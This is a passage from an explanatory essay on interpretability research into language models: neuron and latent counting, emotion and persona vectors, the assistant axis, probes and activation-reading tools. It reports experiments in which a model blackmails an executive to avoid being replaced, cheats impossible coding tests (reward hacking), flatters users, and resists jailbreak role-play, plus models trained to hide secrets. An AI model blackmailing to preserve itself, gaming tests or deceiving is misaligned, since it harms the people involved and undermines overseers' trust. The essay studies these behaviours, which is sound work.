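A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides firmer tests on another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that its predictions depend mostly on the strongest activations. This sparsity doesn't reduce the number of kinds of state, however, because a neuron that is weak on one text may be strong on another.

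Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents describe each neuron they studied, then tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' activity. Using a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its activity with values guessed from the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

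### Counting by what a neuron adds

Researchers at Anthropic got a similar result by looking mainly at neurons' effects. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpreted neurons' output vectors and tested these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

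One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps the model produce "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its triggers make it look like another cat and car neuron, and the automatic description of when it is active doesn't mention John, but its effect is the same in both cases. As with the two latents for "the" and for possessives, Armstrong's test favours the label based on effects, "adds John". Cammarata, too, now thinks of neurons less as nouns such as "car" and more as gates that control what passes through the network.

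Two other findings count against older objections to using neurons as units. A neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers can compare neurons at different depths. Facts are spread over many neurons, and researchers usually have to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represent related concepts, so a fact can be readable even if it has no neuron of its own.

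Neurons are also useful in practice, though not always the best choice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If a trained combination of activations detects something better than any selected neuron, the relevant information is probably spread over several neurons.

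### Combinations of neurons

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks Cammarata's essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still seem to him to have mixed meanings. He also worries that a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks might, when active together, be part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so labelling every neuron individually would leave most of these possible combinations unchecked.

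The eggs and cubes show that labels for single neurons can mislead even when every label is accurate. Suppose the layer has two neurons, with activities *c* + *s* and *c* − *s*, where *c* (colour) and *s* (shape) are each +1 or −1, as before.

| Object | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Red egg | 2 | 0 |
| Blue cube | −2 | 0 |
| Red cube | 0 | 2 |
| Blue egg | 0 | −2 |

Each of the four poles responds to exactly one type of object, so an audit would find that all of them have one main function. That gives us the four-feature list, but we stipulated that the network uses colour and shape. The next layer can recover colour by adding the two neurons' activities and shape by subtracting them. Turning a blue egg into a red one requires changing both activities.

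This network has two features, two neurons and no superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists features like these, which are at right angles to one another but not aligned with the neurons, as one of three ways neurons can be mixed without superposition. Cammarata could therefore be right that researchers overestimated superposition and still be wrong about the best units. How often large models work like this example is an empirical question. The circuits that Arora and colleagues found suggest that MLP neurons are often good units, but models have other parts too. Goodfire's own chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need different tools for the residual stream and for attention, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

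Another objection concerns the choice of test texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) wants the descriptions tested on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from its prompt. Safety researchers care most about behaviour in unusual situations, where a description that works on ordinary web text may fail. testingthewaters also sensibly proposes that an explanation should at least predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

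### Hundreds of thousands of kinds

If the neuron advocates are right, neurons are the causally active units that the sparse-kinds view requires, but there are a great many of them. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, would have 307,200 kinds of state, or up to 614,400 if we count each neuron's two poles separately.

The *Neuron Persona Library* gives an idea of how many neurons might pass a loose causal test, which requires only that changing a neuron changes what the model does. It pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron pushed up, it answered that it was a smallpox virus. That neuron passes the test, but it would be a mistake to conclude that Qwen3-8B has a smallpox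 state. The pushes were so strong that the added vector was at first longer than the typical activation it was added to, and a random vector of that length might also have produced odd replies. The experiment also used only one question, and an AI model assigned the labels.

A stricter test of causal efficacy would remove some neurons from the list, but the list would probably still be too long to be economical. Many neurons seem to have narrow functions that matter on the relevant text. Cammarata describes one for the feeling of being proved right when something cheap outperforms a more expensive rival, and says that neurons for feelings and social cues are among the most common he has found.

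Cammarata thinks the detail in neuron-level explanations is valuable. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*, he calls "deception" a useful initial frame, but expects the components behind deceptive behaviour to have finer structure. He thinks this structure matters for alignment and is hard to discover without looking. One model might deceive through neurons for flattery and saving face, and another through neurons for bluffing in games. A monitor that looked for a single "deception" state could treat these alike or miss one of them. Cammarata hopes that mapping a whole network will be easier than picking out only the parts people care about, because each neuron researchers understand constrains the explanations of its neighbours.

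Until such a map exists, people will have to group neurons to get a readable explanation, and they can test the groups as well as the individual neurons. When Arora and colleagues adjusted their six groups in the Dallas example, five changed the model's top answer as expected, and the sixth, labelled "state", left it unchanged.

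## Intervention experiments on emotions, character traits and reportable thoughts

Researchers can test whether a mental word such as "desperate" applies to a model by finding a direction in the model's activations associated with the word and steering the model along it. If the model then acts as we would expect a desperate person to act, the direction causally affects its behaviour. It is harder to show that "desperate" is the right name for that direction.

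### 171 emotion words

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began by having the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "worthless", with twelve stories on each of 100 topics. They instructed the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms. In one story about desperation, a man checks his bank balance every hour and takes his headphones to a pawn shop.

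They ran the model on the stories and recorded its activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way through it, then averaged them over each story from the fiftieth token onwards. The vector for "desperate" is the average for the desperate stories minus the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these probably reflect something other than emotion.

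On ordinary text, each vector was most active on passages that fit its label. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an emotion can be decoded from a text without any model of how the character feels. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers whatever the context. The stories never named the emotion, but averaging the word vectors in a story was enough to pick the right one of twelve emotions 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

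Sofroniew and colleagues also used prompts whose results such an average could not explain. In one, a user says that they have taken some Tylenol, their pain has gone, and they want more. Changing one digit of the dose, from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg, made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers. An average of fixed word vectors would shift by the same small amount even if the substance were harmless, such as flour.

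The vectors are also arranged sensibly. The axis along which they differ most runs from fear to joy, accounts for 26% of the variation, and correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The second axis accounts for 15% and roughly tracks arousal (how intense or agitated an emotion is). When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten clusters, the smallest contained only "amused" and "playful", while the largest had 41 words, including "terrified", "puzzled" and "amazed". "Nostalgic" was in the same cluster as despair and shame.

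These results don't establish how many kinds of emotional state the model has. One could count 171 kinds, or ten, or describe emotion with two dimensions, but the researchers chose the 171 words and tried several numbers of clusters, and the two main axes leave out 59% of the variation.

### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

In the best-known experiment, the model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that a new system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised such tests so readily that it never blackmailed anyone in this one.

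The other experiment gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task was to add up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The model could admit that this was impossible, or it could cheat by checking whether the first few numbers were evenly spaced and then applying a formula that is wrong for most lists. Researchers call this kind of cheating *reward hacking*.

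The table gives the results for the replacement scenario and the list task. Every push was 5% as long as a typical activation.

| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the researchers went from steering strongly away from the "desperate" vector to steering equally strongly towards it. With the "calm" vector, cheating instead fell from about 65% to about 10%.

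In the programming transcripts, the model cheated more often when the researchers steered it towards "desperate", but its reasoning showed no visible sign of emotion. This is evidence against the idea that the model imitates the way desperate people write and then acts in keeping with what it has written. Steering away from "calm" did change the tone, producing outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

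Steering also affected how readily the model flattered people. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it agree more with dubious claims, and steering away from them made it harsher. For example, when a user believed that their paintings predicted the future, the model without steering suggested sealing a dated painting with a witness and waiting to see what happened. With strong steering towards "loving", it called the paintings a profound gift.

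Pushing activations in any direction might disturb a model enough to make it misbehave, so it matters how the effects of different vectors compare. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone can't explain the results. Arousal alone can't either, because "nervous" and "desperate" are both agitated states, yet steering away from "nervous" and towards "desperate" both raised the blackmail rate. The less nervous model sounded confident and expressed fewer moral reservations. Steering towards anger raised the rate only at low strength. At high strength, the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as leverage.

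These differences are good evidence that the vectors carry more specific information than "something is wrong". They also show that counting only blackmail misses other effects. A strong push away from "calm" also made the model email everyone about the affair, which the graders did not count as blackmail.

### Emotions that do not last

The emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, so a vector can be active on one phrase and inactive on the next. They are therefore not evidence that a model described as desperate will stay desperate for a while, though a reader may expect it to.

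The model uses much the same emotion vectors for the assistant, the user and characters in a story. It has a second set for the emotions of the other person in a conversation, and the two vectors for a given emotion are nearly perpendicular. Steering with the second "angry" vector made the model apologise, as if the user were angry. The two vectors count as two kinds of state if we classify states by the vector that carries them, but as one kind if we classify them by the emotion represented.

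Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more lasting state by training a classifier on dialogues in which people felt one thing and talked about another. It identified the feeling 39–83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But the ordinary passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state might still exist in a form the classifier could not detect. The model can also retrieve information from earlier text as needed, which would let it behave consistently without keeping any emotion active.

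The researchers also tried to build a vector for hidden anger, using dialogues in which an angry person stays outwardly calm. The vector was active when people said things like "I am not angry", and steering with it made characters deny their feelings. The researchers concluded that it represents deflecting anger, not feeling it. Steering with the deflection vectors had little or no effect on blackmail, as one would expect under that interpretation.

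Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, objects to Sofroniew and colleagues' term "functional emotions" because emotions in animals reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's representations change its output without that wider reorganisation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly treats the results as evidence of emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues accept much of this. They do not claim that the model feels anything, and they use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that are modelled on emotional humans and driven by these concepts.

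For the question of how many kinds of state to posit, the objection mostly limits what we can predict from the word "desperate". The word can help explain why the model cheated on a task, even if the state had to arise anew at each step, but it gives no reason to expect the model to still be desperate when the user changes the subject.

### Evil, flattery and invention

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applied a similar method to character traits, mainly evil, sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and a tendency to hallucinate (invent facts). According to The Decoder, researchers found a vector for each trait by comparing a model's activations when it displays the trait with its activations when it doesn't. They tested the method on small open models, including Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. *Persona vectors* reports that the vectors can track changes in a model's personality during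 use and help to predict and control such changes.

A researcher has to describe a trait before looking for it. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which also extracts persona vectors, defines an "evil" persona as one that seeks to harm, manipulate and cause suffering out of malice and hatred. Its "loser" persona lacks confidence, gives up easily and has a history of setbacks. Each definition combines features that can occur separately. A person can manipulate others without hating them, and someone with a history of setbacks may be persistent. If the examples used to build a vector show all of a persona's features at once, we can't tell from the vector whether the model treats them as one trait.

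### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) relied less on choosing a trait in advance. They collected 275 roles, including lawyer, jester, ghost and hive, and had three open models answer 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. After using a language model to remove answers that did not fit the role, they averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role. They then looked for the directions along which these vectors differed most.

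The first direction was very similar in all three models. Reviewers, analysts and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The models' normal behaviour as an assistant was close to the end with reviewers and analysts. The later directions were harder to interpret, and the third was quite different in each model. When the analysis was repeated with 240 traits instead of roles, the first direction again separated traits expected of an assistant, such as "calm" and "methodical", from traits such as "flippant" and "bitter".

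For their experiments, Lu and colleagues defined the *assistant axis* more directly, as the average activation in normal use minus the average across the roles. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on another identity. When asked its name while playing a debugger, Qwen 3 32B normally answered that it was Qwen. Under moderate steering, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience, and under stronger steering, it claimed to pray to the god of the code. The other two models also produced mystical or theatrical prose when steered strongly enough.

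Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) tell the model to play a character who would help with harmful requests. These worked 65–89% of the time, and steering towards the assistant end of the axis made them work less often.

A milder intervention, *activation capping*, changes an activation only if it has moved too far from the assistant end. If *v* is the axis, scaled to length one, and *τ* is the lowest permitted reading along it, the rule is

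*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0).

If *τ* is 3, capping adds 2*v* to an activation with a reading of 1, which raises the reading to 3, and leaves an activation with a reading of 5 unchanged. The researchers set *τ* at about the average reading for the normal assistant. In two of the models, capping reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of general ability. This is better evidence about normal operation than the mystical debugger, because capping never pushes a reading beyond a value that the model often reaches by itself.

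Models also moved along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users described emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. So a model's position on the axis, like the activation of its emotion vectors, seems to depend heavily on what it is responding to.

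The "Assistant" direction apparently began as something closer to "helpful professional", and later training added the association with being an AI, so "Assistant" may not be the best name for it. Lu and colleagues also used the direction to steer two base models, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Steering made them more likely to complete "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would, and less likely to mention a religious purpose.

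### Words the model is ready to say

Emotion vectors and persona vectors both start from a human category, while *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, starts from the model's vocabulary. Its method, the *Jacobian lens*, finds a direction for each token the model can produce.

A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers computed how a small change to the activation at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. They averaged this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix *J* for each layer. Multiplying an activation *h* by *J*, then applying the model's usual last step to convert the result into word scores, gives a ranked list of words that *h* tends to make the model say, now or later.

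Averaging shows how a direction tends to affect a word's score across contexts. Suppose pushing along one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.4 in each of ten contexts, while pushing along another raises it by 2 in one context and has no effect in the other nine. The averages are 0.4 and 0.2, so the lens associates the first direction more strongly with "spider", even though the second has a larger effect in one context.

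When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. In the middle layers, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts" and "consciousness", none of which were in the prompt or the reply. On other prompts, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or a planted instruction in search results.

The paper compares these representations to the *global workspace*, which a theory of human consciousness describes as a limited-capacity store through which many specialised brain processes share information. The theory's supporters use it to explain why people can report and deliberately reason with some of what their brains process, while the rest is processed automatically. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

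The researchers selected these directions for their effect on the model's output, so the model's ability to report them is unsurprising and less informative than the other results. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently and drew simple inferences, but it did poorly at more complex reasoning. The directions also interact with more of the model's weights than other directions do, as one would expect of a format that many parts of the network share.

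The best evidence comes from testing a prediction about training. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it acts when it isn't. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the original situations without interruption, even though the training had not covered that behaviour. In those situations, the lens now showed words such as "honest" and "integrity", and removing those representations undid most of the improvement. General training in ethics could explain the improvement, but it doesn't so easily explain why removing these particular representations reversed most of it.

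The authors call this set of representations small and privileged, but "small" means that only a few are active at once. The full set has one direction for every token in the vocabulary, usually tens of thousands or more in current models, which is more than the number of dimensions in the activation. Without a limit on how many directions can combine, they might be able to describe any activation, and the authors acknowledge that their choice of limit is somewhat arbitrary.

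The lens also mostly misses concepts that take more than one token to express. And a list of words doesn't show how they fit together, which was Chalmers's objection to lists of active concepts.

### What a successful push establishes

Joshi and colleagues distinguish a *control handle*, which changes behaviour when someone intervenes on it, from a variable that the model uses to produce the behaviour. Steering establishes that something is a control handle. They reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes".

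Pushing towards "desperate" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, so added desperation is enough to cause more blackmail, but this doesn't show that desperation caused the original 22%. Pushing away from "desperate" lowered the rate to 0%, which is better evidence that it did. However, pushing towards "calm" also lowered the rate to 0%, and pushing towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced it. Some of these pushes may have suppressed blackmail in some way other than reducing desperation.

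Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the scenario without steering, fifty times each, and found that versions in which the model blackmailed more often tended to have higher "desperate" readings before the model began to reply. Each version's reading was the same in all fifty runs, so this correlation is based on only six prompts.

A steering vector may also change several things at once. Suppose the "desperate" vector were 0.8*d* + 0.6*r*, where *d* is a direction for desperation and *r* is a perpendicular direction for disregarding rules. A push of 0.05 would then add 0.04 of *d* and 0.03 of *r*. If only *r* affected cheating, the experiment would give the same result, and researchers would wrongly attribute it to desperation. Something like this may happen to a limited extent. When the researchers asked the model how it felt and steered towards "desperate", they also raised the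 probability that it would answer "angry", "guilty", "afraid" or "nervous".

The extraction method produces a vector for any set of stories, so obtaining a vector doesn't show that the category is natural rather than arbitrary. If we pool the stories for "sad" and "triumphant", the method gives the midpoint of the two original vectors. Steering with this vector would probably change behaviour too, even though "sad or triumphant" is the sort of disjunction that Armstrong rejected.

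The evidence for "desperate" over "sad or triumphant" is that it carries over well to new cases. The researchers derived the vector from stories about topics such as unpaid rent and failed careers, none of which involved programming. Yet the vector was also active when the model detected, partway through a programming job, that it had used 501,000 tokens of its budget, and it affected cheating on impossible tests. Joshi and colleagues count this kind of transfer as support for calling a direction a real variable, along with evidence that the direction affects one concept and not others. The emotion vectors transfer well but do less well on specificity.

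Large pushes are a separate problem, because they can create states that never occur in normal use. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the model's preferences by having it choose between pairs of 64 activities. Steering towards "blissful" made activities more attractive, but the pushes were half as long as a typical activation, ten times the strength in the table above. When the model described defrauding elderly people under a push of 0.3, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote cheerfully about making someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. The researchers accept that strong steering can impair the model's understanding of its input, so some of the change in preferences may come from misreading the options.

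Without steering, the "blissful" readings for the 64 activities ranged from −0.019 to 0.038. If the steering strengths are on the same scale, a push of 0.5 is more than ten times the highest reading, while the pushes of 0.05 in the table are only slightly above it. The blackmail and cheating results would then be better evidence about ordinary operation than the preference results.

### Kinds, summaries or both

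A state can be a sparse kind even if it summarises finer states, as temperature summarises the motion of molecules. Assuming that Kim's exclusion argument doesn't rule out all higher-level causes, the summary counts as a kind if, once it is fixed, the finer details make little further difference to behaviour, as Woodward's conditional irrelevance requires.

The assistant axis partly fails this test when the effect is harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues had Qwen 3 32B play different roles and then answer harmful requests. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end of the axis, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across all the roles, the correlation between position and harm was 0.39–0.52, so position accounted for about 15–27% of the variation in harm. The axis is a useful summary for predicting harm, but it leaves out which character the model is playing.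 It better explains whether the model will say it is an AI, since steering along the axis changed that in all three models.

"Desperate" is a stronger candidate for a kind. Slightly strengthening or weakening its vector shifts behaviour in opposite directions, the effects differ from those of neighbouring emotions, and the vector still affects behaviour in contexts very different from the stories used to derive it. Nobody has shown that the finer details of the underlying neural activity are irrelevant. Researchers could test this by producing the same "desperate" reading with different sets of neurons and checking whether the model cheats equally often. If it does, "desperate" names a higher-level sparse kind. If one set of neurons leads to cheating and another to pleas for help, the word covers at least two kinds.

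The case is weaker for most of the other 170 words. Finding a vector for "irate" and another for "furious" doesn't show that the model has two kinds of state, and the researchers tested only some of the vectors on blackmail or cheating. "Evil" and "loser" are probably best treated as summaries until someone separates the components in their definitions. The Jacobian lens identifies a store of reportable concepts with a causal role in the model, but an entry such as "panic" still has to be tested separately, by removing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

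## Which descriptions predict behaviour best

The abundant-descriptions view requires that a word such as "panic" help to predict what a model will do, and researchers can measure whether it does. They compare two predictors that get the same information, except that only one also gets a description of the model's internal state. The description often doesn't improve the prediction, because simple methods that don't use it are surprisingly good.

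### Latents against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no questions about pieces of text, such as whether a headline made the front page. They ran the language model Gemma 2 9B on the texts and trained two kinds of probe to answer the questions. Ordinary probes used the whole activation at one layer, while SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 latents whose activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing scores 0.5.

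Someone who tries many detectors and reports the best result on the test data can easily overestimate how well that detector works. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated an engineer who picks a method using separate validation data, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the results. With plenty of balanced data, the engineer picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 questions, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also didn't help on average with few examples, when one answer was rare or when some labels were wrong.

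They also did worse on unfamiliar inputs. One latent, automatically labelled "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English text. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its score fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase. Another latent scored 0.82 at telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop.

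An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for latents, perhaps partly because its baseline was weak. When SAE probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, they beat probes on the last token for 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. They beat a better ordinary probe, which also used the whole text, for 8.7%. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported that SAE probes did worse than ordinary ones at detecting harmful requests, and scaled back its work on sparse autoencoders.

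### Detecting a concept and producing it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both detection and steering. It took lists of 500 concepts from the labels of existing latents for two Gemma models. For steering, a judge model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply that includes the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0.

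| Method | Detection (guessing = 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

"Difference in means" is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it, much like the method behind the emotion vectors. Using labelled examples to choose a latent raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so many of the failures came from badly labelled latents rather than a lack of suitable ones. But counting words did about as well, which suggests the detection test was fairly easy.

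The ordinary probe was almost the best detector and one of the worst ways to steer. To see how this can happen, suppose an activation has two numbers, (*c* + *n*, *n*), where *c* is the strength of the concept and *n* is an unrelated disturbance. The best detector has direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second number from the first and recovers *c* exactly. But adding (1, −1) to the activation raises *c* by 2 and also lowers *n* by 1, which might garble the reply. If *n* has the same average in texts with and without the concept, the difference in means points along (1, 0), and adding it changes only *c*. A direction can therefore predict a property very well without being the direction in which the model represents it. If the model never uses the property, steering along any direction for it won't change the model's behaviour as intended.

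Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly defended sparse autoencoders. They labelled latents by matching them to the tags that Stack Exchange users give their posts, instead of asking a language model for labels. Latents matched to tags from several forums steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters and had scored 0.615 in AxBench. Prompting still worked better. Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best matches between latents and tags in each test, so their result shows that some latents have accurate labels and causal effects, but not that a sparse autoencoder has a good latent for every concept an engineer might need.

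### Concepts nobody thought to look for

In all these comparisons, researchers chose the concept in advance, which removes the main reason for having a dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends that when the target is known, researchers compare latents with ordinary probes that have the same information. Citing work by Peng and colleagues, it adds that a reusable vocabulary of features can still help researchers explore when they have no target.

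Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent for ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the sentences it flagged were indeed ungrammatical, and when three language models voted on 1,000 of the labels, they rejected 25%. An ordinary probe could identify the same kind of error, but the researchers checked this only after the latent had made them suspicious. A detection score doesn't measure how a latent helps researchers notice such a problem.

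DeepMind's team has since made usefulness on a task its main standard. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda explained why the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. He cited Anthropic's work on models that recognise when they are being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. The accompanying post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends choosing a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for a safety goal. It advises researchers to try prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning first, and to design something more complicated only when these fail.

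By this standard, explanations should posit a new kind of state only if it improves on a simple baseline. A commenter on the post objected that the most important discoveries would fail such a test, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The post leaves room for curiosity-driven projects, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end. That seems a reasonable rule for a team deciding what to work on next year, but it is less suitable for deciding which states a model has, because a state can affect behaviour even if nobody has found a use for knowing about it.

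### Asking another model about the activations

Sparse autoencoders limit researchers to a fixed list of latents, even if the list is very long. Some newer methods describe activations in ordinary sentences, so their vocabulary is unlimited. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, next to a question such as whether the text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, they replaced its activation *h* at each placeholder with

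*h* + |*h*| · *v*/|*v*|,

where *v* is an activation from the model under study. The scaling makes the added vector exactly as long as *h*, whichever layer *v* came from. The oracle learned from about a million examples. Some asked about instructions the other model had received, some asked yes-or-no questions about a text, and some asked for the words just before or after the activation.

The researchers then tried the oracles on models trained to conceal information. Some had been trained to hint at a word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed hidden, encoded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. These are good results for a tool that had not been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. But on one of the three secret-keeping tests, it did worse than simply having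 the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is", which requires no access to activations.

An oracle is itself a capable language model, so it can answer correctly without drawing on anything interesting in the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model given only the input text matched or beat such methods on common tests. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes one version of the problem as *text inversion*, in which the oracle infers roughly what the nearby text was and paraphrases it. The oracle's answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when pressed for detail, it confidently made things up. In an example from *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the model under study was counting arrangements of plates, but the oracle mentioned the letters in "BANANA".

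Oracles' answers also come without a measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tried five ways to estimate it. For free-text answers, the best-calibrated method was to ask the same question twenty times and measure how often the answers agreed.

### Training a model to describe activations

A researcher has to know what to ask an oracle. *Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, need no question. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of text. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study, a *verbaliser* that turns activations into text and a *reconstructor* that turns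 text into activations. Training repeats four steps:

1. Record an activation *h* from the model under study, which does not change during training.
2. Feed *h* to the verbaliser in place of a word, and have it write a description.
3. Give only the description to the reconstructor, which produces a guess, *ĥ*.
4. Measure the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

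These steps don't require the text to be readable, and in early experiments some runs produced gibberish even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be attending to at the end of each text. This keeps the descriptions readable, but some of Opus 4.5's assumptions probably remain in them.

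The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the NLA's error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The summaries alone gave scores of about 0.3–0.4, and training raised them to 0.6–0.8.

Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so the two copies were probably not using a secret code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used edited descriptions to steer the model. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the description mentioned the rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house",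 though the method worked only about half the time.

### Useful descriptions with false details

The descriptions contain many false statements. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split descriptions from four NLAs released by Anthropic into separate claims and checked each against the text the model had read. The text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of them. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names.

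This figure probably overstates the problem, because a claim about what the model plans to write next might be true of the activation even if nothing in the text supports it. The descriptions were also informative enough that a judge who saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

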